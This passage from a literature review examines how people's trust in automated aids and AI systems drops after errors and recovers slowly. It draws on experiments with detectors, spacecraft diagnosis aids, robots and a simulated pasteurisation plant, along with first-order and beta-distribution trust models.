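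Vafa and colleagues trained a program on these judgements to predict when people would revise their estimates. On average, it predicted a 46 percent chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. In one of their examples, people are unlikely to change their minds about whether a model can answer a complex chemistry question after it gets a basic question about colour right, but are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. This fits the Bayesian argument, but Vafa and colleagues warn that such examples do not hold everywhere.

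Both studies assume that people carry a judgement over from one task to another, and other research supports this. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Someone who believes this will treat a failure at one task as a sign of failure at others, and may keep doing so long after seeing that the aid's weaknesses are isolated.

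These experiments used AI systems that newer ones have since replaced. Dreyfuss and Raux call ChatGPT 3.5 an older model, and one of their examples of an absurd failure, a miscount of the r's in "strawberry", comes from the same period. Failures by these older systems are not evidence that current ones fail at the same things. The findings about people may still hold, since people can judge any machine by what they themselves find difficult. Whether they are wrong to do so has to be checked again for each new system.

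### Lower expectations without lower use

A more recent experiment found that errors on easy tasks affected what people thought of an AI tool but had no clear effect on how much they would pay to use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) examined what AI researchers call a "jagged frontier", where a system fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard. The researchers expected people to be especially put off by failures on easy tasks.

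Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, which ranged from three boxes in a row to larger diagrams with forks. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. For some participants it failed on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of its results and bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams. A participant whose bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price paid that price, used the tool, and earned 50 cents if it succeeded. Under these rules, it made sense for participants to bid what the chance was worth to them.

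More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids differed little by the difficulty of the diagrams, averaging 23 cents after errors on easy ones and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Participants who saw easy errors did lower their expectations of AI more, as measured with questions such as whether using AI made them more productive. The result was significant in Anthis and colleagues' one-sided test (p = 0.036), but would not have been in a two-sided test at the usual threshold. Papenmeier and colleagues, whom they cite, similarly found in 2022 that people thought a model less accurate when it failed tasks labelled "easy". Together, these results suggest that easy errors harm people's opinion of a machine more reliably than they reduce its use.

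Anthis and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that people may tolerate an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see it clearly. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, and people don't trust it less for that. Participants in the experiment saw the diagrams in order of difficulty or the reverse, so the pattern was easy to spot. They also saw the tool's overall score, much like the participants in the soldier task who received continuous feedback.

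The averages could also hide a real effect. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for help with simple diagrams and more for help with complex ones, and one who noticed the opposite pattern should do the reverse. Both might bid about the same on average, despite having learned different things about the tool. Participants also had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so their bids partly reflect how well they thought they could do that.

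Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors did bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test. If it holds up, it would mean that people who know little about AI are the most likely to lose trust over an easy error, which fits the idea that people rely on projection when they lack knowledge about AI.

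### Severe errors and obvious errors

An error can be obvious without being serious. A detector that misses a soldier in plain view during a training exercise makes an obvious error with no consequences. If it misses a well-hidden sniper in a war, people may die, but the operator has no reason to lose trust in it until the sniper fires. An experiment that compares obvious, serious errors with subtle, trivial ones cannot show which property reduces trust.

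In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 participants imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each participant saw an AI system classify 14 images. Some saw no mistakes, and the rest saw one, which was always a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake was either severe or mild, and came on the first image, on the last image or at a random point in between. Everyone rated their trust in the system once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5.

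Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Freel and colleagues report an effect size (partial eta squared) of 0.04, which would be small to moderate, but the value calculated from their test statistic is about 0.01.

Timing mattered more. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came on the last image, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. This difference came mainly from the military setting, where trust was almost a full point lower after a severe final mistake than after a mild one. In the social media setting, no two conditions differed significantly. When Freel and colleagues left out participants who saw no mistake, severity and timing still had significant effects, but the evidence that severity mattered more at the end was weaker (p = 0.08).

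Correct classifications could follow any mistake except the final one. Participants may have given it extra weight because it was recent, or they may have lost just as much trust after an early mistake and regained it by the end. One participant described thinking the system was a bad tool when it got the first image wrong, then changing their mind as it got the others right.

It is harder to say whether severity alone caused the differences. Before the main experiment, 117 other people rated candidate images as highly severe or not severe, and the researchers used those ratings to choose the images. The ratings showed that the errors differed in severity, but not that they were equally obvious or strange. One participant complained that the system's mistake could have ended lives "where a human would not have made that mistake", which is a complaint about both consequences and obviousness.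 Some of the effect of severity could therefore come from participants also finding the mistakes hard to excuse.

The comparison of equally useless answers from Dewey better isolates the effect of the type of error, because the practical result is the same. It suggests that a strange error reduces trust more than a reasonable one. A similar test of severity would hold obviousness constant and vary only the consequences, for example by using the same misclassified image in every condition and changing what happens as a result.

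### Misses and false alarms

False alarms and misses can also differ in how obvious they are. A false alarm gets the operator's attention, and if she checks, she finds nothing there. A miss produces no alert, so she may not notice it. If people seem to react more strongly to one type of error, that may only be because they notice it more often.

Researchers who study alarms also distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, means carrying on without checking when the aid is silent. Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, linked false alarms to compliance and misses to reliance. Frequent false alarms give an operator reason to ignore the alarms, and frequent misses give her reason to check for herself when the aid is silent.

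Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested whether these differences remain when both types of error are equally noticeable. In their experiment, 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-warning aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount with both, but participants complied with more alarms from the miss-prone aid and relied more on the aid prone to false alarms when it gave no warning.

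This is sensible, because an aid that misses many dangers but rarely gives a false alarm is worth believing when it sounds one. The similar loss of trust fits the second experiment by Madhavan and colleagues, in which misses and false alarms did similar damage. People may lose trust according to how clearly they see an aid's errors, and use the type of error to decide when to ignore the aid. A researcher who recorded only whether participants obeyed alarms would conclude that false alarms do more damage, while one who recorded only whether participants checked while the aid was silent would conclude that misses do.

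Jackson and colleagues studied aids that were unreliable throughout, so their results may not carry over to a single obvious error. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a set of slides from the same line of research, calls the error rates of about 30 percent in earlier experiments unrealistically high. An operator who sees that many errors soon learns which of the aid's signals to believe, but someone who has seen only one false alarm from a good aid cannot yet know whether its errors are usually false alarms.

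## The case that trust drops at once

An error on an easy task can justify a large loss of trust, but that loss can still happen slowly. The case for a fast loss starts with Muir, who adapted theories of trust between people to machines and predicted that trust would fall rapidly and recover slowly. Hoffman and colleagues similarly wrote in 2013 that trust can break down rapidly when a system makes conspicuous errors.

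The strongest version of the claim is that one obvious error does most of its damage to trust before the operator next rates the aid, and that only a long run of correct answers can undo it. The simplest learning rule can't produce both the fast drop and the slow recovery. If an operator's trust falls three quarters of the way to a lower level in one trial, the same rule brings it three quarters of the way back up in one trial once the aid works again. Anyone who accepts Muir's prediction has to explain why errors affect trust more strongly than successes do.

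One explanation for a sudden drop in trust is that people reason carefully about errors. In the earlier Bayesian example, it took 15 correct answers to make up for one error on an easy case. Other explanations involve less careful reasoning and lead to different predictions about when trust should fall suddenly.

### An aid that either works or does not

Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, uses a calculator to illustrate the perfect automation schema, the all-or-nothing view of machines. A working calculator gets every sum right if the user enters the numbers correctly, so one wrong answer means it is broken. A person who gets one sum wrong, though, will probably get the next one right. Someone who thinks of every automated aid as being like a calculator will therefore judge an aid more harshly than a person for a single mistake.

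Suppose an operator expects a working aid to be right 99 percent of the time and a useless one to be right half the time. When she notices the first error, she reclassifies the aid as useless, and her estimate of its accuracy falls from 99 percent to 50 in one step. A second error barely changes that estimate. A trivial error should do nearly as much damage as a serious one, since either proves that the aid is imperfect. A few correct answers shouldn't restore much trust, because even a useless aid is right some of the time.

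Some evidence fits these predictions. Ross reports that Muir and Moray found in 1996 that small errors greatly reduced trust compared with perfect performance, while further increases in error size reduced it by less and less. Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang found in 2001 that people underestimated how reliable imperfect diagnostic aids were. However, underestimating an aid's reliability is a much milder reaction than deciding the aid is useless.

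Lee and See describe a result that fits the schema less well. In work by Muir and Moray and by Moray and colleagues, a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large fault that always produced the same error. Both faults show that the automation is imperfect, so the schema doesn't explain the difference. But an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers ten litres too much, and can't correct for one that is sometimes two litres over and sometimes two litres under. Operators seem to have cared more about whether they could still use the automation than about whether it was perfect.

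Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues tested the schema more directly in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015). Their questionnaire measured high expectations of automation separately from all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works or doesn't. Participants filled it in, worked with imperfect aids and rated their trust. People who thought in all-or-none terms lost more trust after errors, but people with high expectations did not. The two beliefs were only weakly related, so many people must have held one without the other.

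This doesn't fit well with Dzindolet and colleagues' explanation that people lose trust because they expected a nearly perfect machine. A participant who forecasts 14 errors in 200 photographs has high expectations, but she may still think of reliability as a matter of degree. If the questionnaire is right, the people who lose trust abruptly are those who think of reliability as all-or-none, and the average forecast doesn't show how many of them there are. The evidence is correlational, though, so some other difference between all-or-none thinkers and other people could explain the result. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues describe the research on the schema as conflicting, with more recent studies contradicting the earlier evidence for it.

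### Trust that comes from a category

Trust may also collapse quickly if it never depended on the aid's own record. Lee and See point out that people often trust someone because of the category she belongs to. They trust an engineer they have never met because engineers have to meet educational requirements and follow regulations. An operator may similarly trust a new aid because her employer approved it or because similar products have worked well.

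Lee and See call this kind of trust fragile. It rests entirely on what the category tells people to expect in normal operation, so an abnormal event can remove its whole basis. They cite a 2002 study by Malhotra and Murnighan, in which the researchers removed binding contracts that had defined people's roles, and trust between those people declined substantially. Lee and See suggest something similar may happen with automation, but the study did not test this.

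Category-based trust is easy to confuse with the perfect automation schema, since both involve categories. But a nurse who trusts an alarm because a regulator approved it need not think that approved alarms are perfect. She might expect them to be right nine times in ten. If hers then sounds for a patient who is plainly well, she may doubt that the approval means much, and she has no experience with the alarm to give her another reason to trust it. A colleague who has seen the same alarm get hundreds of patients right does have one. Category-based trust should therefore collapse mainly among new users, whereas the schema predicts a collapse at the first noticed error, however late it comes.

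New users' initial trust seems to depend little on performance. Lee and See report that when Muir and Moray gave operators a written description of what an automated system was for, the operators began with high trust in its purpose. Some evidence also suggests that a good record protects trust. Fox and Boehm-Davis found in 1998 that trust was more resilient when automation started out reliable and got worse than when it started out unreliable and improved. People apparently gave the aid some credit for the many correct answers they had seen before its first errors.

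### Bad events count for more than good ones

Lee and See report that bad experiences with another person affect trust more than good ones. The same seems true of automation, where the system's worst behaviour affects trust the most. This asymmetry, often called negativity bias, does not require people to think in categories.

*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* describes an experiment in which 35 university students mentally rotated shapes to find which of five images matched a reference image. On each of 60 trials, they chose an answer, saw the automation's prediction and then gave a final answer. Wrong advice reduced trust more than correct advice increased it in most of the situations the researchers compared.

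Students lost the most trust when their first answer was wrong and the automation wrongly confirmed it. They lost the next most when their first answer was right and the automation disagreed. The second case is closer to an obvious error, because the student had already found the correct answer. Students also lost more trust when their final answer was wrong, so part of the loss seems to have been a reaction to the result. Someone who rejects bad advice may notice the error clearly and still forgive it because it did no harm.

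Negativity bias predicts that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, but not how quickly trust falls. Suppose each success raises an operator's trust in an aid by one point and each failure lowers it by 20. She could lose all 20 points before the next trial, or five points on each of the next four trials as she thinks about what went wrong. Failures count for more than successes in both cases, but trust drops abruptly only in the first.

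The asymmetry can even make trust decline gradually over a session. With the same numbers, an aid that is right nine times out of ten gains nine points of trust and loses 20 in every ten trials, a net loss of 11. Negativity bias does explain the second half of Muir's prediction, the slow recovery, because an operator needs 20 successes to make up for one failure.

### Trust ratings after a failure

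That ratio was invented for the example, but *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) estimated one close to it from an experiment. In the experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault. Before accepting the diagnosis, a student could check it by opening displays of tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

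The students had practised for about four hours without the aid and had passed a test of finding faults themselves. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis. The analysis of trust compared two groups. For one group, the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses over four half-hour blocks and then a wrong one. For the other, it followed the same schedule but also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. Everyone rated the aid's trustworthiness on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end.

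In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks. The aid then made a wrong diagnosis at the end, after 20 correct ones, and trust fell sharply to slightly below where it had started. This is good evidence for a fast fall, because participants gave the final rating soon after the error, with no further diagnoses in between. However, the experiment stopped there, so the ratings can't show whether trust would have kept falling.

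The result also counts against the explanations that the students expected perfection or based their trust only on what kind of system the aid was. They knew that it would sometimes be wrong, and they had seen it work for two hours. Its 20 correct diagnoses in a row did little, if anything, to protect their trust from a sudden fall.

Trust also fell sharply in the group that saw a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid was then right five times in a row before these students next rated it, but their trust was still visibly lower. It recovered slowly over the next two blocks without reaching the other group's level. Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one early failure. That figure is approximate because the last rating before the second failure came after about 15 correct diagnoses.

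The second failure reduced trust considerably, though less than the first had. The perfect automation schema predicts a smaller second loss, but it also implies that the second failure should hardly matter. If the students had put the aid in the "useless" category after the first failure, it is hard to see why 15 correct diagnoses would have raised their ratings. Their trust seemed to vary by degree, falling quickly and rising slowly.

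The students' behaviour recovered less than their ratings did. Those who had seen an early failure opened an average of 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent among the others. This difference lasted for the whole session. When the aid was wrong at the end, two of the 44 students who had seen an earlier failure accepted its diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. These totals include two further groups who worked with the aid for a shorter time. An early loss of trust therefore made the students better at catching errors without making them stop using the aid.

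These errors were only moderately obvious, because a student had to open the right displays and understand how the readings fitted together to see that a diagnosis was wrong. An experiment with a four-legged robot came closer to the kind of failure anyone would notice. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) asked 30 participants to work with the robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks for a small wall the participant was building. In the other, it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left.

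In each task, the robot first succeeded and later failed in a way the researchers had scripted. Participants filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire after each event, and the researchers reported average overall trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average trust | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 65.3 | 65.2 |
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
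| Gain from the success | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| Loss from the failure | 19.5 | 20.1 |

When the robot failed, overall trust fell by about 20 points from one rating to the next, roughly twice as much as it had risen after a success. Scores on some questions fell further. The score for whether the robot met the needs of the task dropped from 86 to 41 when it failed to fetch bricks and from 81 to 42 when it failed to count them.

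The fall looks larger when measured from the peak just before the failure. The first failure left trust only 8.3 points lower than it was before participants had worked with the robot. The robot's happy face and short confirmation after each success may have raised the earlier scores on their own. The next rating after each failure came after the robot had apologised, so it is unknown whether trust would have stayed at 57, recovered or fallen further without an apology. The ratings show that a large loss of trust can happen at once, but not that the whole loss does.

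The second fall in trust was about as large as the first, which also counts against the idea that one error permanently changes how operators classify an aid. Before the second fall, a single success had raised participants' trust from 65.2 to 74.2, even though they had already seen the robot fail. An operator who had decided that the robot was useless would not have regained trust so easily.

Naderi and colleagues also compared the five participants with the most favourable attitudes toward robots with the five with the least favourable. After a failure, the first group lost only a modest amount of trust and still trusted the robot more than they had at the start. The second group reacted more strongly. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and liking robots is different from expecting them to be perfect. But the comparison is consistent with the 2015 questionnaire study's finding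 that people who think well of automation do not necessarily lose trust in it fastest.

Failures don't always reduce reported trust. Ross describes a 1998 study by Gempler and Wickens in which people relied heavily on displays of air traffic information. Several automation failures dramatically reduced their performance, but their reported trust did not change. If people stop checking an aid because they trust it, they may never connect a bad result with its errors. The case for an immediate fall in trust is therefore strongest for errors that the operator can't miss.

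### Thresholds in reliability

Other researchers have said that trust falls rapidly once an aid's reliability drops below a certain level, but they use "rapidly" in a different sense from the one that would support Muir's prediction. Lee and See collected three estimates of this level: 90 percent (Moray and colleagues, 2000), 70 percent (Kantowitz and colleagues, 1997), and 60 percent (Fox, 1996).

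A threshold describes how trust changes with reliability. Suppose an experimenter gives four groups aids that are right 95, 90, 85 and 80 percent of the time, and asks each participant for one trust rating after an hour. The average ratings are 82, 80, 50 and 47. Trust is much lower at 85 percent than at 90, so the threshold lies between them. But the 85 percent group could have lost trust at the first error or gradually over the hour, and the ratings would be the same either way.

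The reverse is also possible. An operator might lose the same amount of trust immediately after every error. Her trust would then drop abruptly in time, but a graph of her trust against the aid's reliability would slope down evenly, with no threshold.

An operator who keeps track of how often the aid has been right can lose trust suddenly when its record falls below a threshold, such as 90 percent. If the aid has been right on 18 of 20 cases, its record is exactly 90 percent, and a third error lowers it to about 86. Her trust then collapses at once, though the first two errors hardly affected it. Early errors are more dangerous on this account because they lower the record more. One error in the first five cases leaves it at 80 percent, while one error after 20 correct answers leaves it at about 95.

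The spacecraft experiment is a rough check on this explanation. Students who saw 20 correct diagnoses before the first wrong one had watched an aid that was right about 95 percent of the time, which is above all three thresholds. Their trust still fell sharply, so a poor overall record cannot explain the drop.

The estimates also vary too much to serve as a general rule. Lee and See conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust, and that the level depends heavily on the system and the situation. A reliability percentage doesn't show whether an aid fails on easy cases or hard ones.

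### The same error from a person and from a machine

If people expect machines to be perfect but expect other people to make mistakes, an error should reduce their trust in a machine more than their trust in a person. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced that term. In one task, participants forecast how well business school applicants would do as students. Some first saw a series of forecasts by a statistical model and how each had turned out. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or on a human's.

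Participants who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The result resembles the coupon choice in the soldier-detection task. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

Participants chose after watching a whole series of forecasts, so their confidence could have collapsed at the first bad one or declined throughout the series. The phrase "more quickly" therefore does not refer to a measured sudden fall. A numerical forecast is also almost always wrong by some amount, so watching a model miss by five points, then 12, then three is quite different from watching a reliable detector overlook one soldier in plain view.

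In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that participants gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. This seems to contradict the findings above, but these participants had generally not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People can prefer an algorithm at first and penalise it heavily once it errs, as the perfect automation schema predicts.

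Two other experiments suggest that machines don't always fare worse. In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) compared trust in automation with trust in a human partner. According to Lee and See, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller. Others thought they were handing it to another operator, but the same automatic controller ran the pump.

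This arrangement kept the pump's behaviour the same and changed only who participants believed was running it. Trust dropped quickly in both groups when performance declined, which supports Muir's prediction of a rapid fall but weakens the explanation that people hold machines to special standards. Participants' trust was more closely related to whether they handed over control when they thought a machine was running the pump. If they thought a person was running it, their decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they appeared to that person.

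Ross found a difference in the other direction. Her participants watched short video clips, supposedly from unmanned ground vehicles searching an office building. They had to spot terrorists, unconscious civilians and explosive devices, with recommendations from two teammates. Depending on the group, participants believed the teammates were two people, two robots of the same type or two robots of different types. Ross had used an earlier experiment to identify the clips people found easy, so she could tell which of the teammates' errors would be obvious.

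After an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a teammate they thought was human than with a robot that had made the same error. The calculator analogy would suggest the reverse. One possible explanation is that people know what is easy for a person, so they assume that a human colleague who overlooks an armed man in the middle of a room was careless or incompetent. A robot might have failed for some technical reason that doesn't apply to the next room. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants also reacted less strongly when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when a person did.

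Ross measured agreement, which is a form of reliance, so the finding does not show that people trusted the human teammate less. Participants could also follow a second teammate's advice instead. The different measures may explain some of the disagreement with Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants made a single choice about future pay, while Ross's had to decide what to do about the next recommendation.

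## The case that trust declines over several interactions

The main evidence that trust declines over several interactions comes from experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s. Participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats juice to kill bacteria. The plant had a juice pump, a steam pump and a steam heater, and participants could run each one by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They rated their trust after each run of the plant rather than after each decision.

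During some trials, the plant did not follow its settings. With a 20 percent fault, for example, a pump set to 50 might deliver about 40 or 60. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that both temporary faults and faults that continued from trial to trial affected trust over several trials.

When the detector misses a soldier in plain view, it contradicts an answer the operator is sure of, but when a pump is faulty, she may need time to work out what is wrong with it. The plant results therefore show how trust responds to failing equipment, and trust may respond differently to an obvious error.

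### One equation for slow and nearly sudden loss

Lee and See describe the change in trust with a first-order equation. In its simplest form, trust tends toward a level that depends on how well the automation is working, and after each trial a fixed share of the gap remains:

new trust = target + r × (previous trust − target)

Here r is the share of the gap between trust and its target that remains after each trial. Suppose an operator's trust is 80 out of 100 when a lasting fault lowers the target to 40. If r is 0.7, 70 percent of the 40-point gap remains after one trial, so her trust is 68. It falls to 59.6 after the second trial and 53.7 after the third. Less than a third of the eventual loss has happened by the first rating, so the decline is gradual.

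If r is 0.1, her trust falls to 44 after one trial and 40.4 after two. The loss would look sudden on a graph, though the equation is the same. The time constant is the number of trials it takes for the gap to shrink to about 37 percent of its original size. It is 2.8 trials in the slow case and 0.4 in the fast one. More than half of the loss happens by the first rating whenever r is below 0.5, or the time constant is below about 1.4 trials.

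This is why Lee and See can write both that the effect of a fault is not instantaneous and that its largest part comes immediately. In the slow case, trust falls by 12 points on the first trial, 8.4 on the second and 5.9 on the third. The first drop is the largest, but it is only 30 percent of the total. Both statements are true for any r between 0 and 1, so we need the numbers that Lee and Moray estimated to tell whether trust fell suddenly or gradually in the plant.

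### The numbers from the plant

Those numbers appear in Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report that adapts Lee and Moray's 1992 equation for fighter pilots. With the constants multiplied out, the original equation is:

Tₜ = 0.570 Tₜ₋₁ − 0.740 Fₜ + 0.296 Fₜ₋₁ + 0.062 Pₜ − 0.013 Pₜ₋₁

T is trust on a scale from 1 to 10, F is the size of the fault, and P is performance as a percentage of the best possible. The subscript t means the current trial, and t−1 means the one before. Lee and Moray coded average fault sizes of 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the actual size of a fault varied at random around these averages.

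The first term carries 57 percent of the previous trial's trust over to the current one. In the simple equation, an r of 0.57 would make the decline gradual, with only 43 percent of the loss occurring on the first trial. But the two fault terms speed up the decline. A fault lowers trust by 0.740 for each unit of its size. If the fault was also present on the previous trial, the equation adds back 0.296 per unit, so operators reacted most strongly to a fault when it was new.

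Take an operator whose trust is 8 and whose pump develops a 35 percent fault, with performance held constant. The equation gives these values:

| Type of fault | Before | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, on trial 1 only | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Lasting, from trial 1 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

The effects spread over several trials, as Lee reported, but with the lasting fault, about 72 percent of the eventual loss of trust happens on the first trial. The best-known evidence for a gradual decline therefore shows an abrupt drop followed by a smaller gradual one.

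Performance usually falls during a fault as well, which makes the loss of trust less concentrated on the first trial. Only about 54 percent of the effect of a lasting fall in performance occurs on that trial. If a 20 percent fault also reduces performance by ten points, about two thirds of the combined loss of trust occurs on the first trial. If performance changed more slowly, perhaps because the operator was still learning to cope with the fault, the loss would be spread out further.

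Lee and See give some reason to separate the effect of faults from the effect of changes in performance. Operators rated their trust on separate scales for the plant's purpose, its process (how it worked) and its results. The presence of a fault affected the process ratings most, while changes in performance better explained the results ratings. An operator can notice at once that a pump is malfunctioning but need longer to learn how the fault affects the juice.

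The equation uses only one earlier trial because adding ratings from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. Older trials still affect trust indirectly, since each rating contains part of the one before. But two operators with the same trust, fault and performance on one trial should respond in the same way to the next, whatever happened on earlier trials.

The constants also describe change per trial rather than per minute. Raeth and Reising ran their adapted equation on a simulated combat mission in 12-second steps. They report researcher Victor Riley's comment that the plant simulation ran at a much slower pace than military flying. If people keep 57 percent of their old trust from one run of a plant to the next, it doesn't follow that pilots keep 57 percent from one 12-second step to the next. Raeth and Reising also added the effects of danger and a longer memory for past events,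 partly from theory. Their curves are predictions for imaginary pilots and cannot show how fast real pilots lose trust.

### Faults that pass and faults that stay

In the table, trust after the first trial is the same for both kinds of fault. It differs only afterwards, when one operator sees the pump work again and the other does not. Lee and See give a maintenance problem that someone repairs as an example of an acute failure, and a software bug, which persists, as an example of a chronic one.

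After one obvious error, an operator cannot tell a passing glitch from a permanent limitation, and how much trust she should lose depends on which it is. The soldier detector's miss looks acute because it is over as soon as the next photograph appears. But if the detector missed the soldier because it can only detect contrasts, it will miss the next soldier like him too.

According to Lee and See, trust falls during a chronic fault only until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. For instance, once an operator has learned to correct for a pump's constant error, the error no longer harms her performance. The equation accounts for this only indirectly, through the improvement in her performance. Riley found in 1994 that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

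The equation also gives a much faster recovery than Muir predicted. After a temporary fault, the operator regains about 83 percent of her lost trust on the next trial. In the spacecraft experiment, however, trust was still visibly lower after five correct diagnoses. One difference is that a run of the plant gives an operator far more to observe than one diagnosis does. Another is that Lee and Moray's operators could watch the plant's output throughout, while the students had to open several displays to check whether the aid was right.

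Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller reduced operators' trust in that controller but not in similar controllers that worked independently of it. This suggests that operators did not conclude that automation in general was unreliable. In the detection experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, errors on easy trials did make participants distrust the aid on difficult ones, but the same aid judged both kinds of trial, so participants had better reason to connect them.

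### Trust fell, but operators kept the same controls

In Lee and Moray's experiments, operators rarely switched to manual control soon after a fault, although Muir's prediction of a rapid loss of trust suggests that they would. Most kept their existing allocation of manual and automatic control.

Lee and See call this tendency to persist inertia, and they use the term both for the carry-over of trust from its previous level (the 0.570 in the equation) and for an operator's tendency to keep using a controller, or keep working by hand, after her opinion of the controller has changed. Reliance can persist because trust falls slowly. In the worked example where r is 0.7, an operator whose self-confidence is 50 has no reason to switch until the fourth trial, when her trust drops just below 50. Reliance can also persist because of habit or the effort of switching, in which case a large and immediate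 loss of trust may leave her behaviour unchanged.

In Lee's second experiment, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. These figures measure how well the model explains use of the controllers, not how well the first-order equation explains trust. Because trust ratings were an input, a model could predict use very well whether trust had fallen in one trial or in ten.

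Part of that success may be due to people seldom changing what they were doing. If one operator runs a pump automatically all session and another runs it by hand, knowing each one's bias is enough to predict most of their choices. In Lee's third experiment, these biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes toward automation. The same kind of model also described people's use of the controllers under different fault conditions, so the result did not depend on one set of faults.

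Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, later modelled the same problem as a series of linked decisions. In their model, an operator's preference for automatic or manual control carries over from one decision to the next and changes with experience. An operator who doesn't switch after a fault may therefore have noticed it, because the earlier preference can persist.

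Small differences in trust can grow through the same process. Suppose two operators both have a self-confidence of 60, but one trusts a controller at 62 and the other at 58. The first turns it on, sees it work, and trusts it more, while the second works by hand and doesn't see it work. Lee and See suggest that this feedback may account for the large differences between people in their trust in automation. After an hour, the two operators could hold very different opinions of the same controller, even though no single event caused the difference.

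Trust can also decline gradually because people who trust an aid less check it more often, and so notice more of its errors. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and operators in Lee's fourth experiment likewise monitored untrusted automation more often. Suppose an aid gets one case in ten wrong, and an operator who trusts it checks one case in five. She will notice an error about once every 50 cases. If her trust falls and she starts checking four cases in five, she will notice one about every 12 or 13 cases. The aid's error rate hasn't changed, but she now notices four times as many errors, and her trust may fall further.

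Trust could plausibly decline this way over many interactions, without a delayed reaction to any one error. This process matters less for obvious errors, because an operator who has already spotted the soldier can see that the detector is wrong without checking.

### Separate weights for successes and failures

The first-order equation cannot produce a fast fall and a slow recovery from the same r. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoid this problem with a model that counts successes and failures separately. They represent an operator's trust as a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and the predicted level of trust is its average:

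trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight, wˢ, to α, and each failure adds another fixed weight, wᶠ, to β. The two weights and the starting values of α and β are the four numbers that describe an operator. For most of the people Guo and Yang studied, the weight for failures was larger than the weight for successes.

Suppose an operator starts with α = 80 and β = 20, so her trust, α/(α + β), is 0.80. In Guo and Yang's illustration of their model, each success adds 20 to α and each failure adds 50 to β. One failure therefore lowers her trust to 80/150, or 0.53, and the next success raises it only to 100/170, or 0.59. She needs ten successes in a row to get back to 0.80. Muir predicted this quick loss and slow recovery, and the model produces it without assuming that operators believe machines are either perfect or useless.

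With a failure weight of 100, five times the success weight, she would need 20 successes to return to her starting level, which is the number Reichenbach and colleagues estimated from the spacecraft experiment. The order of events doesn't affect the final level in this model, so 20 successes followed by one failure would also return her to that level. The students who saw 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one ended up slightly below their starting level. The match is rough because it depends on the assumed starting values, but it shows that one set of weights can account for both results.

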